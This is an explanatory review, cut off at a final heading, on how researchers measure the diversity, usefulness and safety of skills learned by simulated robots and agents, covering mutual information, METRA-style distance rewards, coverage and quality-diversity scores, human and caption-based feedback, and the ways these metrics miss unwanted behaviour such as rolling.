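# Judging the Safety and Desirability of Learned Robot and Agent Skills: Metrics, Human Feedback and What Both Miss

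## What a learned skill is and what it means to judge one

Skill discovery is a branch of machine learning in which a robot, usually a simulated one, learns a set of behaviours before anyone gives it a task. A common test subject is the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that can move forwards or backwards along a line. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained one with a leading method that rewards only variety. Its users wanted it to run, but it learned to roll in both directions, flipping over in more than 70% of its trials when it learned from camera images.

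The cheetah did well by the standard of its training, because rolling carries it a long way and it learned many different ways to roll. On a real robot the same movement could break something, and no part of the training reward reflected that risk. Someone therefore has to judge whether the finished set of skills is good, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what "good" should mean.

### Policies, rollouts and skill codes

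The learning program, or agent, works in steps. At each step it receives a description of its situation (the state), chooses an action and may receive a number (the reward). Training adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which is now nearly always a neural network. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a beginner's guide to this kind of trial-and-error learning, writes a policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For the half-cheetah, the state is a list of 18 numbers, including the angle of the front tip, and the action is a list of six numbers, one for each motor. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the simulator restarts after 200 steps. One recorded run is called a rollout, trajectory or episode.

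A plain policy gives one way of behaving. To get several from one network, researchers add an input called the skill code, z, and the policy becomes π(a|s, z). The program draws a random value of z at the start of each run and holds it until the run ends. A skill is the policy with z held at one value. All skills share the same network weights, so one network might make a simulated cheetah trot forward under one code and somersault under another.

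In *Diversity is All You Need*, an early paper on the method, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) drew z from a fixed list and attached it to the state. Yang and colleagues used four continuous numbers for the cheetah, so its skills form a continuum and can't be counted. In both cases, the whole set of skills is the skill library. The codes mean nothing by themselves, so anyone who wants to know what (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.1) does has to run it and watch.

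The reward ties each code to a behaviour. In the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, a second network predicts which code is active from the states the robot passes through, and the robot receives more reward when the prediction is correct. If two codes produced the same motion, the network could only distinguish them at chance, so training pushes their behaviours to differ. The half-cheetah learned to run in both directions at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along curves of many shapes, but never in a straight line. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) reports that similar rewards produced behaviours including "head walking" and static poses that resemble yoga.

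### Why anyone wants a repertoire with no task behind it

The usual alternative is to write a reward for each task, and Eysenbach and colleagues give several reasons for avoiding it. Some tasks give rewards so rarely that an untrained agent moving at random may never find one. Others need a person to supply the score, which is much harder to get than more practice in a simulator. Written rewards also tend to produce behavior their writer didn't intend. Yang and colleagues tried to fix this on the cheetah with a hand-coded score for running minus a score for flipping, but it did poorly. Finally, people may not yet know which tasks an agent could learn in an unfamiliar environment, and a repertoire of learned skills partly reveals this.

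A downstream task is one given after the skills have been learned. The simplest approach is to try each skill on the task and keep the one that scores best. A more flexible approach is to train a second policy, called a controller, to choose among the skills. Yang and colleagues trained a controller to move a robot along a line to a goal placed at random between −10 and 10, with a reward of 10 for reaching it. Every 50 steps the controller chose a skill, which controlled the robot until the next choice. Eysenbach and colleagues suggested that people might also select among learned skills to convey what they want, and that artists might use the skills to animate characters.

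In arrangements like this, the skills are frozen, so the controller can choose among them but cannot change them. If the library contains only rolling skills, the cheetah will roll to its goal. Faults in the library carry over to every later use. This is the practical reason for judging the library itself before anyone knows the task.

Software agents built on language models also keep skill libraries, stored as text or code. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, found that the word "skill" is used for at least six kinds of object. It defines a library as a collection of skills with some means of retrieving or combining them. In the common SKILL.md format, described in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), each skill has a short description in ordinary language, which the agent uses to choose a skill. The description serves the same purpose as z in a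 robot, with the advantage that a person can read it.

### Five questions about one behaviour

Researchers ask at least five questions about skills like these. Are the skills different from one another? Are they useful for downstream tasks? Are they desirable, meaning that people would choose this behavior over another? Are they safe? Are they acceptable to people nearby? An answer to one question is often taken as an answer to another.

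Whether a skill is distinct, useful, desirable, safe or acceptable depends on something that has to be specified first. A skill is distinct only relative to a set of skills and to whatever is used to tell them apart. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that a slight change in the states is enough for a program to separate two skills that a person would call the same. Usefulness depends on the task. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) give the example of a football player, who needs to run and kick the ball but not to sleep or paint, however distinct those skills are. Desirability depends on whose preference counts, and researchers usually assess it by asking which of two recorded behaviours is better. Safety depends on which hazards are listed. Acceptability depends on a bystander, who may have had no say in the preferences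 and may not know what the robot will do next.

A drawing in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, an earlier paper by the same team (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025), shows how a skill can be different and useful without being desirable. A humanoid robot has to deliver a glass of water and carries it on its back. The skill is certainly different from carrying the glass in the hand, since the posture differs at every step and any program that compares states would separate the two. It is useful because the water arrives, and a reward function that checks only for a glass at the destination would give it full reward. Hardly anyone would prefer it, so it fails on desirability.

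Whether a slow, steady crawl is safe depends on which hazards are listed. It passes if the list covers only collisions and falls, but may not if the list includes water on the floor. A machine that approaches bent double might also unsettle the person waiting for the drink, even if it never comes within a metre of them.

Other versions of the delivery fail in other ways. Suppose the robot walks up at full speed with the glass in its hand and stops a hand's breadth from the person's face. It hits nothing, and someone comparing videos may well prefer this to the crawl, but the person in the chair still flinches. A robot that stays in the kitchen frightens nobody and spills nothing, but it doesn't deliver the water.

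### The objective and the grade

An objective is the quantity that training pushes up, and a metric is the quantity that researchers report afterwards. When the two are the same, a good score is weaker evidence of a good skill than it looks.

If a team trains skills to be distinguishable and then reports how often the guessing network names the right code, a score near 100% shows that the optimisation worked but is little evidence that the skills differ in a useful way. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) explains why for mutual information, the quantity behind the reward of Eysenbach and colleagues. Mutual information measures how much can be inferred about the code from the state, regardless of how far apart the states are. Two skills that lean the robot one degree to the left and one degree to the right can therefore reach the same maximum as two skills that walk to opposite ends of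 a field, and leaning is easier to learn.

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) scored how a simulated ant explored a space with a hole in it, adding one for each one-unit square of floor it visited that was safe and subtracting one for each that was unsafe. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues scored 4.2 on average, and that of Park and colleagues scored 1,179. But Park and colleagues' method also taught the cheetah to roll, so a high count of safe squares doesn't show whether anyone would want the robot to move the way it does.

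The problem is harder to spot when the same written rule is used for both training and evaluation, because the evaluation misses whatever the rule missed in training. For the cheetah, Yang and colleagues had a language model write a test that flags a flip when the angle of the robot's front tip exceeds π/2 radians, or 90 degrees. If a team trained against this test and then used it to count flips, a cheetah that moved with its body pitched at 80 degrees and its nose to the floor would never trigger the flag. It would lose no reward for this gait in training, and the evaluation would record zero flips. Luan and colleagues come close to this arrangement. A program that follows written task rules supplies the "good" and "bad" labels during training, and their safety score applies the same kind of rule to the result.

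Such a grade still has some use. Although high scores are hard to interpret, a low score on the very thing the robot trained for is enough to show that the method failed.

Testing a program on new scenes helps reveal whether it works only on the scenes used to develop it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents assemble robot programs from a library of 30 written skills and revise them after seeing how they run. Each program runs on 4 training scenes, 5 validation scenes that help to pick the best version, and 10 held-back scenes that supply the reported success rate. The held-back scenes don't protect against a faulty definition of success, because the same definition applies to all 19 scenes.

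### People in the training and people in the evaluation

"Human feedback" can refer to part of training or part of evaluation. In training, people answer questions while the robot is learning, and their answers change what it learns. People can also evaluate the finished behaviour, but their judgements change only what readers believe about it.

Yang and colleagues used no human feedback during training. For robots that learn from images, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to compare the simulator's images with descriptions they had written. After training, ten participants watched paired videos of a simulated humanoid, one from the new method and one from the older method that had taught the cheetah to roll, and picked the more "twisted" of the two. They chose the new method 90% of the time. Because the participants had supplied none of the training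 signal, their judgment is better evidence than another CLIP score would be. But it supports only a narrow conclusion, since "twisted" was the word that had guided the training and participants were not asked whether a twisted humanoid is worth having.

The 2025 method of Hussonnois and colleagues is designed to learn from people's comparisons between recorded segments of behaviour. In the main experiments, however, a written reward function supplied the answers, and the same function scored how well the finished skills were aligned. In a follow-up, the researchers gave 1,400 answers themselves in about an hour, and a model trained on those answers then supplied the rest while the robot learned.

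Even if real people gave all the feedback during training, the second job would still need to be done. The robot learns from a model fitted to a limited number of their answers, and long optimisation against that model can produce behaviour that none of them ever saw. Someone who marked every flip as bad may never have seen the gait in which the robot keeps its nose to the floor.

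## Diversity as algorithms measure it

Researchers use three main measures of how much skills differ from one another. Mutual information measures how well a state identifies the skill that produced it. Distance-based objectives measure how far the skills carry the robot in different directions. Coverage scores count the places or kinds of behaviour that the whole skill library reaches. The first two usually serve as training rewards, while coverage is more often used to evaluate the skills after training.

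### Mutual information

The mutual information between states and skill codes, I(S;Z), is the amount by which seeing a state reduces uncertainty about the code:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the code before observing the robot, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains after observing one state. With eight equally likely codes, H(Z) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the code can be identified from any single state, H(Z|S) is zero and the mutual information reaches its maximum of 3 bits.

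Nobody can calculate H(Z|S) exactly for a robot, because that would take the true probability of every code in every state. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate it with the network that guesses the code, called the discriminator. Its output q(z|s) is the probability it assigns to code z in state s. The estimate is a lower bound, meaning that on average it cannot exceed the true value:

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

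E is an average over the states s in many runs, each with its own randomly drawn code z. The term log q(z|s) is zero when the discriminator gives the right code a probability of one, and it falls as that probability falls. Each code is drawn with probability p(z), here 1/8, so −log p(z) adds a constant 3 bits. A discriminator that always gives the right code a probability of one half scores −1 + 3 = 2 bits, and one that gives all eight codes equal probability scores −3 + 3 = 0. The true value may be higher than the bound, because a poorly trained discriminator can miss real differences. The expression in brackets is also the robot's reward at each step.

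Eysenbach and colleagues add a reward for acting as randomly as possible within each skill, to guard against skills that differ only slightly. A skill that moves erratically stays recognisable only if it keeps well away from the states other skills visit, so the randomness should push skills apart.

Suppose a robot has eight skills that all stand still, with the knees bent at 10, 12, 14 and so on up to 24 degrees. A second robot has eight skills that walk in eight compass directions. After the first few time steps, the knee angle identifies each skill of the first robot and the position identifies each skill of the second. If the discriminator can tell the skills in each library apart, both libraries get the same score, the full 3 bits.

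*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with a small maze. In one set of four skills, each skill stays on its own square. In the other, each skill splits its time evenly between two squares of its own. Mutual information can also be written as H(S) − H(S|Z), the variety of states overall minus the variety within each skill. The first set scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits and the second 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The second set covers twice as much of the maze, but the extra variety within each skill cancels the extra variety overall.

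Training tends to produce a dull library of skills, which is easier to learn. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested DIAYN, the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, and DADS, a related method that predicts the next state from the skill code. On the ant and the half-cheetah, skills from both methods changed the state less between the start and end of a run than a random policy did. On a hurdle-jumping task, their skills got worse as skill training continued, which the researchers attribute to a growing tendency toward static poses.

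A common workaround is to show the discriminator only the robot's x-y position. The robot then gets no reward for varying its knee angles and has to travel to different places instead. But somebody has to choose which dimensions count, and differences in any other dimension go unrewarded.

The reward also discourages exploration more directly. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) analysed an agent with N skills and perfect estimates of all the probabilities. The agent can earn up to log N (3 bits for eight skills) in a state it already knows, but earns 0 in a state it has never visited. In a maze with narrow passages, most of the skills learned by existing methods stayed in the first room, within the area a random policy already reached. This fits the view in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) that mutual information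 mainly assigns behaviours to codes and that interesting behaviours must come from elsewhere.

### Adding exploration

One response, from Campos and colleagues, keeps mutual information but adds exploration by splitting training into stages. First, the agent gathers states from across the environment, or a person supplies them. A network then divides these states among the codes. Finally, the policy learns to reach the states that belong to each code. Because the set of states is already fixed, the agent cannot raise its score by staying in familiar places.

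Le Tolguenec and colleagues instead direct each skill towards states that it can reach but that earlier versions of the policies seldom visited. They accept that, with this change, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information.

Training for diversity can conflict with training for exploration. In *AMPED*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one network on a reward for each and compared the weight changes the two rewards produced. The changes conflicted in 99.97% of samples for a simulated two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, and in 78% for a robot arm. Their method removes the conflicting part of one change before combining the two. The percentages apply to their particular rewards, but they are good evidence that training for distinguishable skills does not guarantee exploration.

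### Distance

Distance-based methods build the push to travel into the reward itself. A network φ turns each state into a point on a learned map with as many dimensions as the skill code, and the code z acts as an arrow on that map. When the robot moves from state s to the next state s′, it receives

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The difference φ(s′) − φ(s) is the robot's step on the map. Its dot product with z is large when the step is long and points in the same direction as z. When these products are summed over a whole run, the intermediate points cancel, leaving the displacement from start to finish in the direction of z. Different codes point in different directions, so the skills have to move toward different parts of the map.

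On its own this reward would be easy to exploit. Training also adjusts φ, so the network could multiply every coordinate by a thousand and collect a thousand times the reward while the robot barely moved. A distance constraint rules this out:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y)

Two states can be no further apart on the map than they are under a chosen distance d. To get more reward, the robot has to reach states that are further apart under d.

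In LSD, the 2022 method of Park and colleagues, d is the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that describe two states. This works poorly with camera images, because the difference between two sets of pixels is a bad guide to how far the robot has moved. Their later method, METRA, uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, so two successive states can be at most 1 apart on the map.

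This separates the two example libraries. If the standing robot can reach any of its poses in three steps, it can score at most 3 per run. A robot that walks for 200 steps to a place it could not have reached sooner can score up to 200. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026), for example, still uses METRA's objective.

Researchers disagree about why METRA works. Park and colleagues present it as a replacement for mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that it is closer to the older approach than it looks. They note that METRA in practice limits the average squared length of a step on the map, not the length of every step. With that change, training φ approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information, and the policy's reward amounts to another such bound plus an exploration bonus. A simpler method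 they built on this reading performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. If they are right, the distance may matter less than the exploration bonus. Both groups agree that an agent rewarded only for being distinguishable may not explore.

The map also leaves things out, because METRA uses its limited dimensions for whatever spreads the states furthest apart in time. For a walking robot, that is usually its position on the floor. Park and colleagues say that a two-dimensional map can capture running in all directions without covering every leg pose. In the LSD experiments, the ant's map had almost no correlation with the angles of its leg joints. LSD found more variety when it used 16 separate codes. The ant then learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips, which count as successes by the method's standard.

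### Coverage and archive scores

State coverage is a simpler measure. Researchers divide the floor into squares, run the skills and count the squares that at least one run enters. To evaluate METRA, Park and colleagues drew 48 random skills and used squares one unit wide. For the half-cheetah, which moves only along a line, they counted one-unit intervals instead.

The table applies all three measures to some imaginary libraries. Each robot starts in the middle of a square. The walkers and rollers travel 10 units in 200 steps, the maximum possible speed, in eight evenly spaced directions. The distance column assumes the eight codes are arrows of length 1 pointing in eight evenly spaced directions.

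| Library of eight skills | Mutual information | Average distance reward per run | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still, knees at different angles | 3 bits | at most 3 | 1 |
| Walk in eight directions | 3 bits | up to 200 | 69 |
| Roll in the same eight directions | 3 bits | up to 200 | 69 |
| Walk east under every code | 0 bits | 0 | 11 |

Coverage easily distinguishes the standing robot from the other two. But walking and rolling get identical scores in every column, because a record of x-y squares doesn't include posture. Subtracting hazardous squares, as safe state coverage does, wouldn't distinguish them either, because that score also depends only on where the robot goes.

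Even the eight walkers may be less varied than they appear in the table, and a person might call all eight skills "walking". Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that distance-based methods often learn redundant versions of one behaviour, such as the same gait facing different directions.

One remedy is to measure something other than position. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) measured a four-legged robot's speed, its rate of turning and the direction of gravity relative to its body, which shows tilt. The researchers divided each dimension into 50 bins, then averaged the share of bins that the skills filled across dimensions. Their method, which uses separate discriminators for different groups of measurements, scored 18.3% higher than the best alternative.

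Such a count would distinguish walking from rolling, but it would score rolling higher, because a robot that turns upside down fills more tilt bins. It would also count each dimension separately, so a robot that tilts only while standing could fill the same bins as one that tilts while running. Counting combinations of bins, or cells, would fix that, but ten bins for each of the half-cheetah's 18 numbers would make 10¹⁸ cells. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) describes the resulting choice between far too many cells and cells too large to search well.

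Archive scores add a measure of quality. They come from evolutionary computation, where *Quality Diversity* (2016) drew on the idea that natural evolution improves organisms within each niche. Researchers choose a descriptor of behaviour, such as the direction of travel, and divide its range into cells. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) sets out the usual procedure: the archive keeps at most one solution per cell and replaces it only when a better one turns up in the same cell. Coverage is then the share of cells filled. The quality-diversity score, or QD score, adds up the best quality found in each cell:

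QD score = Σ over cells c of max f(θ), for solutions θ in c

Here f is the quality function. Suppose the cells are the eight compass directions and f is speed on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight walkers with a speed of 0.5 score 4.0. Five walkers with a speed of 0.9 score 4.5, although the robot has no skill for the other three directions. It therefore helps to report coverage alongside the QD score, as *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) does.

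If f is speed, fast rolling scores as well as fast walking. The score can separate them if f is the share of time the robot spends upright, but somebody has to decide that upright is better and write a function for it. Skill discovery is largely an attempt to avoid writing such functions.

The score also depends on how researchers handle the archive. Some methods have no grid and may pack many solutions into one high-scoring region, so *Dominated Novelty Search* places every method's solutions on a common grid before comparing them. A solution can also land in a cell by luck. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) therefore reruns each solution and calculates how often it returns to its usual cell. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed scores that do not divide behaviour into cells.

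### Detecting collapse

Despite these gaps, the measures are practical. None of them needs a person to label behaviour, so a team can compute them throughout training with little effort. Other teams can reproduce the results if they know the exact procedure. For LSD, Park and colleagues counted squares over 200 runs, not 48. In the METRA experiments, they also reported a total over all training runs, which favours methods that visit different places at different times. Two figures both called "state coverage" may therefore not be comparable.

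The measures are particularly good at detecting collapse, in which many codes produce only a few behaviours. In the last row of the table, mutual information is zero because the robot walks east whatever the code. Coverage alone detects collapse less reliably, since one skill that wanders widely can produce high coverage even if the other seven do nothing.

Eysenbach and colleagues used a related number, the effective number of skills, to diagnose an earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, which learned how often to draw each code. The number is exp(H(Z)), calculated with natural logarithms. Eight equally likely codes give 8. If the program draws one code 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time, the number drops to about 1.5. On the half-cheetah, the earlier method soon drew only a handful of skills, because it chose the more diverse skills more often and only those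 got enough practice to improve. DIAYN avoids this by keeping all codes equally likely. However, that fixes the effective number at its maximum, so the discriminator is needed to tell whether two codes produce the same motion.

### The flipping experiment

The clearest test of what coverage misses comes from Yang and colleagues. Their method, FoG (short for "foundation model guided"), multiplies METRA's reward by a score for the state the robot reaches:

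r = f(s′) (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

For the cheetah that learned from camera images, CLIP compared each image with descriptions of a robot standing normally and of one flipping over. The score f was 1 if the standing description matched better and 0 otherwise, so movement into a state that looked like a flip earned nothing.

The researchers trained FoG and six other methods three times each. Four of the seven methods reached similar state coverage but flipped at very different rates:

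| Method | Guidance during training | Episodes with flips |
|---|---|---|
| METRA | None | Over 70% |
| DoDont+ | Demonstrations sorted by CLIP | About 50% |
| DoDont | Demonstrations of good and bad behaviour | Over 35% |
| FoG | CLIP scores during training | Fewest of the four |

A low flip rate isn't enough either. LSD and an agent trained on the CLIP scores alone rarely flipped, but both stayed mostly still. The results for METRA with a hand-coded score are harder to interpret, because the paper's text groups it with the static methods while a figure caption lists it among those that often flipped.

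DoDont trains a classifier on example videos of what the robot should and should not do, then uses the classifier's output to adjust the reward. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on four good and four bad demonstrations until it was more than 97% accurate. The simulated floor changes colour from place to place so that a robot with only a camera can work out where it is. Despite its accuracy, the classifier failed because it relied on this colour instead of the robot's body, and it gave high scores to flipping postures that were absent from its examples.

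The comparison somewhat disadvantages DoDont. Its designers had foreseen this shortcut, so they used a plain floor and gave the learning agent exact state information to make up for the missing colour. Yang and colleagues gave every method only images, which required the coloured floor, so the 35% reflects conditions that DoDont's designers had deliberately avoided. DoDont+ had a different problem, because CLIP had sorted some of its demonstrations wrongly and its classifier was only about 70% accurate.

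A further test of FoG alone is more informative than comparisons between methods, which involve several differences at once. Yang and colleagues randomly changed some of FoG's scores from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1 during training. The more often they did this, the more the cheetah flipped. State coverage stayed at 29 until they reversed half of the scores, at which point the score carried no information about posture and coverage fell only to 26.7.

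## Diversity as people see it

Semantic diversity is the range of kinds of behaviour a person would name after watching a set of skills. A library with a walk, a jump and a crawl has more of it than one with eight walks, even if the eight walks cover more floor. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Guided Skill Discovery* that coverage and distinguishability are only stand-ins for this quality. Their example is a robot arm that moves its joints without any pattern, which can score well on both measures even though a person sees only flailing.

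The mismatch is worse for robots with more joints, because most of the ways a complicated body can move are useless. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, trained METRA on a simulated humanoid whose policy sets 69 numbers at each step. The humanoid's arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random.

Scoring semantic diversity requires a record of how people group behaviour. Researchers have tried asking which behaviours look alike, comparing written descriptions, and having someone sort behaviours into named categories. However, most of the experiments use a program in place of a person.

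### Similarity judgements

People find it hard to rate how similar two movements are, but easier to say which of two is closer to a third. A triplet loss turns such answers into a map on which similar behaviours lie close together. If a person judges behaviour b to be closer than c to behaviour a, the loss for that answer is

L = max(0, m + D(a, b) − D(a, c))

D is the distance between two behaviours on the map, and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero when c is at least m further from a than b is. Training adjusts the network that produces the map until the total loss over all the answers is small.

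Suppose a robot walks east, walks north and rolls east, covering 10 units each time, and a person judges the two walks to be more alike. On a map that records only where the robot ends up, the two walks are about 14 units apart, while the walk east and the roll east are in the same place. With a margin of 1, the loss is about 1 + 14 − 0 = 15. Training can bring it to zero by making the map depend on the body's tilt and not on direction. But another person might pair the walk east with the roll east because both go east, and the original map would already have zero loss for that judgment.

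*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hand-chosen descriptor in an archive with such a map. The method, QDHF, starts with judgements of random solutions. It collects more judgements as it finds better solutions, because a map fitted to clumsy early behaviour may not suit later behaviour.

They tested it on a simulated flat robot arm, which had to reach as many positions as possible while keeping its joint angles as even as possible, and on a small wheeled robot in a maze. The true descriptor was the position of the arm's tip in the first task and the position of the robot in the second. The table gives quality-diversity scores from 0 to 100. The unsupervised descriptors come from four methods that compress sensor data without any feedback, and each column shows the best score among them.

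| Descriptor | Arm, final archive | Arm, everything found | Maze, final archive | Maze, everything found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unsupervised | 18.3 | 53.0 | 22.9 | 40.0 |
| Judgements collected only at the start | 31.8 | 54.5 | 23.7 | 35.6 |
| QDHF | 56.4 | 72.5 | 22.5 | 42.0 |
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The final archive shows how well a descriptor works for deciding what to keep. On the arm, QDHF closed about two thirds of the gap between the best unsupervised descriptor and the true one. In the maze, QDHF found almost as much as search with the true descriptor, but its final archive was no better than one built with an unsupervised descriptor.

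For all of these robots, a program rather than a person gave the answers, calculating them from the true positions. The arm result therefore shows that consistent answers can recover a measure the answerer already uses, but not that people have a consistent measure of robot behaviour.

In the study with people (n = 50), Ding and colleagues used QDHF to generate varied images from a text prompt. The feedback came from a model trained on real human judgements of image similarity. In a blind comparison with ordinary sampling from the same image generator, 66.7% of responses rated the QDHF set as more diverse but only 58.4% preferred it, so some people noticed the extra variety without preferring it.

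In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) get more information from each set of three behaviours by asking which pair is most alike and which is most different. They trained on 25,000 sets from four simulated robots. A program again gave the answers, this time by comparing the share of time each foot touched the ground. Random guessing would get both pairs right one time in six. The learned map got both right 72% of the time for the ant, 66% for a two-legged walker, 56% for the half-cheetah and 31% for a humanoid. Archives built with the learned map scored between a third and a half as high as those built with the true foot-contact measure.

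Wang and colleagues also report that their method predicted the answers better than QDHF on three of the robots, with nearly equal results on the humanoid. However, the comparison used only QDHF's loss function, trained once on a fixed set of answers. It omitted the repeated updating that had raised the arm's archive score from 31.8 to 56.4, so it doesn't show which full method is better.

Collecting 25,000 real answers would take about 18 hours at the 1,400 an hour that Hussonnois and colleagues managed with comparisons. It could take longer, because each of these questions involves three behaviours instead of two.

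Real people have answered questions like this about robots, but for a different purpose. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three paths of a robot arm at a time and asked which two were most alike. They wanted a map from which the robot could quickly learn each user's preferences. In their simulations, a program answered in place of people, using four features: the arm's height above the table, whether it held a cup upright, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. The map still helped when the answers were crowdsourced, but much less.

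People found the paths hard to read on the screen, which was part of the trouble. Some also struggled to weigh one feature against another. Suppose one path keeps the cup upright and passes over the laptop, a second keeps it upright and avoids the laptop, and a third tilts the cup and avoids the laptop. Someone thinking about the drink would say the second path is more like the first, while someone thinking about the laptop would say it is more like the third. This difficulty never arises when a program with fixed weights simulates the answers, which is a good reason to distrust results based only on simulated answers.

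Users can also supply judgements without answering questions. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people customised a robot by browsing videos, sounds and head movements. A triplet loss treated the behaviours a user tried as similar to each other and different from the ones they skipped. These choices mainly record what caught the user's interest, so two quite different head movements would move closer together in the learned embedding if the same user tried both.

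### Descriptions in words

Another approach is to describe each behaviour in a sentence and measure how much the sentences differ. Rho, Li and colleagues call this measure language distance. A language model describes each state, and a second model converts the description into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. For states s and s′ with embeddings e and e′,

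d(s, s′) = 1 − cos(e, e′)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. Two identical descriptions have a distance of 0, and two whose embeddings are at right angles have a distance of 1.

Rho and colleagues used this as the distance d in the constraint that METRA and LSD place on their maps. The robot then earns reward only by reaching states that the language model describes differently. The distance between two descriptions can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third, which a true distance doesn't allow. The researchers therefore applied the constraint only to successive states, and proved that this implies a consistent distance between all other pairs of states.

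The wording of the prompt determines which differences count. In one task, a robot arm started far from a cube. The model had to describe only the distance between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and then only how far the cube had moved. Changing the arm's posture alone did not change the description, so it earned no reward. The learned skills moved the cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as those of the next best method.

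Much of the result is due to the prompt writer's decision that the cube mattered. Rho and colleagues expected language models to judge differences much as people do, but they graded the skills by how far the cube moved and how many one-centimetre squares it visited. They used no human raters, so the experiment shows that descriptions can steer exploration, but not that people see the resulting skills as more varied.

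*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (September 2026) uses descriptions of whole video clips for evaluation. Its robots learn skills by playing against earlier versions of themselves. Ant-shaped robots push each other out of a ring, robot arms play air hockey and humanoids box. In each game, a controller chooses among five or six skills every ten steps. The skills are rewarded for helping to win, and a smaller reward for being distinguishable keeps them different from one another.

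To score a library, the researchers recorded a five-second clip of each skill and had a vision-language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, caption it. The score is the average language distance over all pairs of captions:

D = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

The model had to label any clip it could not interpret "no semantic meaning", and every pair containing that clip counted as zero. Random jittering therefore adds nothing to D, however many forms it takes. For example, five skills make ten pairs, and if every pair of captions is 0.3 apart, D is 0.3. One meaningless clip sets four of the pairs to zero and lowers D to 0.18, and a second lowers it to 0.09.

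The game-trained skills scored about twice as high as the best of three older methods (DIAYN, DADS and METRA) on the ant and the humanoid. On the robot arm, they scored 28% higher. Each figure is an average of three training runs. METRA's skills form a continuum, and the researchers scored only five of them, so its result depends on a small sample.

The scores also measure different things on different robots. For the ant, the model had to answer "no semantic meaning" if it couldn't think of a task for which the behaviour would be useful, so the score mixes variety with the model's guess about usefulness. For the arm, the model had to say which region of the table the arm moved over, so the score is close to state coverage described in words. The humanoid was the only robot for which the model simply had to say what the behaviour meant. All methods on a given robot were scored with the same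 prompt, so comparisons between them are fair, but a gain on the arm reflects something different from a gain on the humanoid.

A score based on single skills also doesn't measure what happens when the agent switches between them. In the air hockey game, each skill only moves the arm to one part of the table and holds it there, and the arm hits the puck by switching from one skill to another. When the boxing humanoid switches from its fifth skill to its second, it leans back out of reach, and switching from the second to the fifth makes it punch hard. Clips that show one skill from start to finish don't include these behaviors.

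The researchers also tested the skills by having five participants, two of them authors, choose skills in real time to steer an ant through a maze, push a cube with an ant and steer the humanoid through a maze. Participants read brief tips and practised for at most five minutes, then made five attempts at each task. At least 21 of the 25 attempts (84%) succeeded on every task.

This test is better evidence than a caption score that people can understand the skills, because players will struggle to steer with a skill they can't predict. However, two of the five players knew the system well, and nobody tried the same tasks with skills from METRA or DIAYN. The test therefore can't show whether libraries with higher caption scores are easier to use.

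Caption scores can be wrong in two directions. First, they can show variety where there is none. Suppose all five codes produce the same walk, but the model captions one clip "The robot is crawling forward" and another "The quadruped advances steadily across the floor". If differences in wording put the captions 0.1 apart on average, the library scores 0.1 even though it contains only one behaviour. A team could estimate this error by captioning one clip several times and reporting the average distance between the captions.

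Comparing captions can also miss differences that matter. "The robot brings a glass of water to a seated person" describes both a robot that stops at arm's length and one that rushes up to the person's face. If both clips get that caption, the measured distance between them is zero. The model also receives only five frames per second, so a quick jerk of the arm could fall between two frames. A prompt that asks about speed and distance from the person might help, but someone would have to know beforehand that these matter.

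A meaningful caption also doesn't imply that the behaviour is welcome. One of the ant's captions describes it flipping itself back onto its feet, which is useful after a fall. METRA's rolling cheetah could get an equally clear caption and raise its skill library's score, even if users don't want it to roll.

### Named categories

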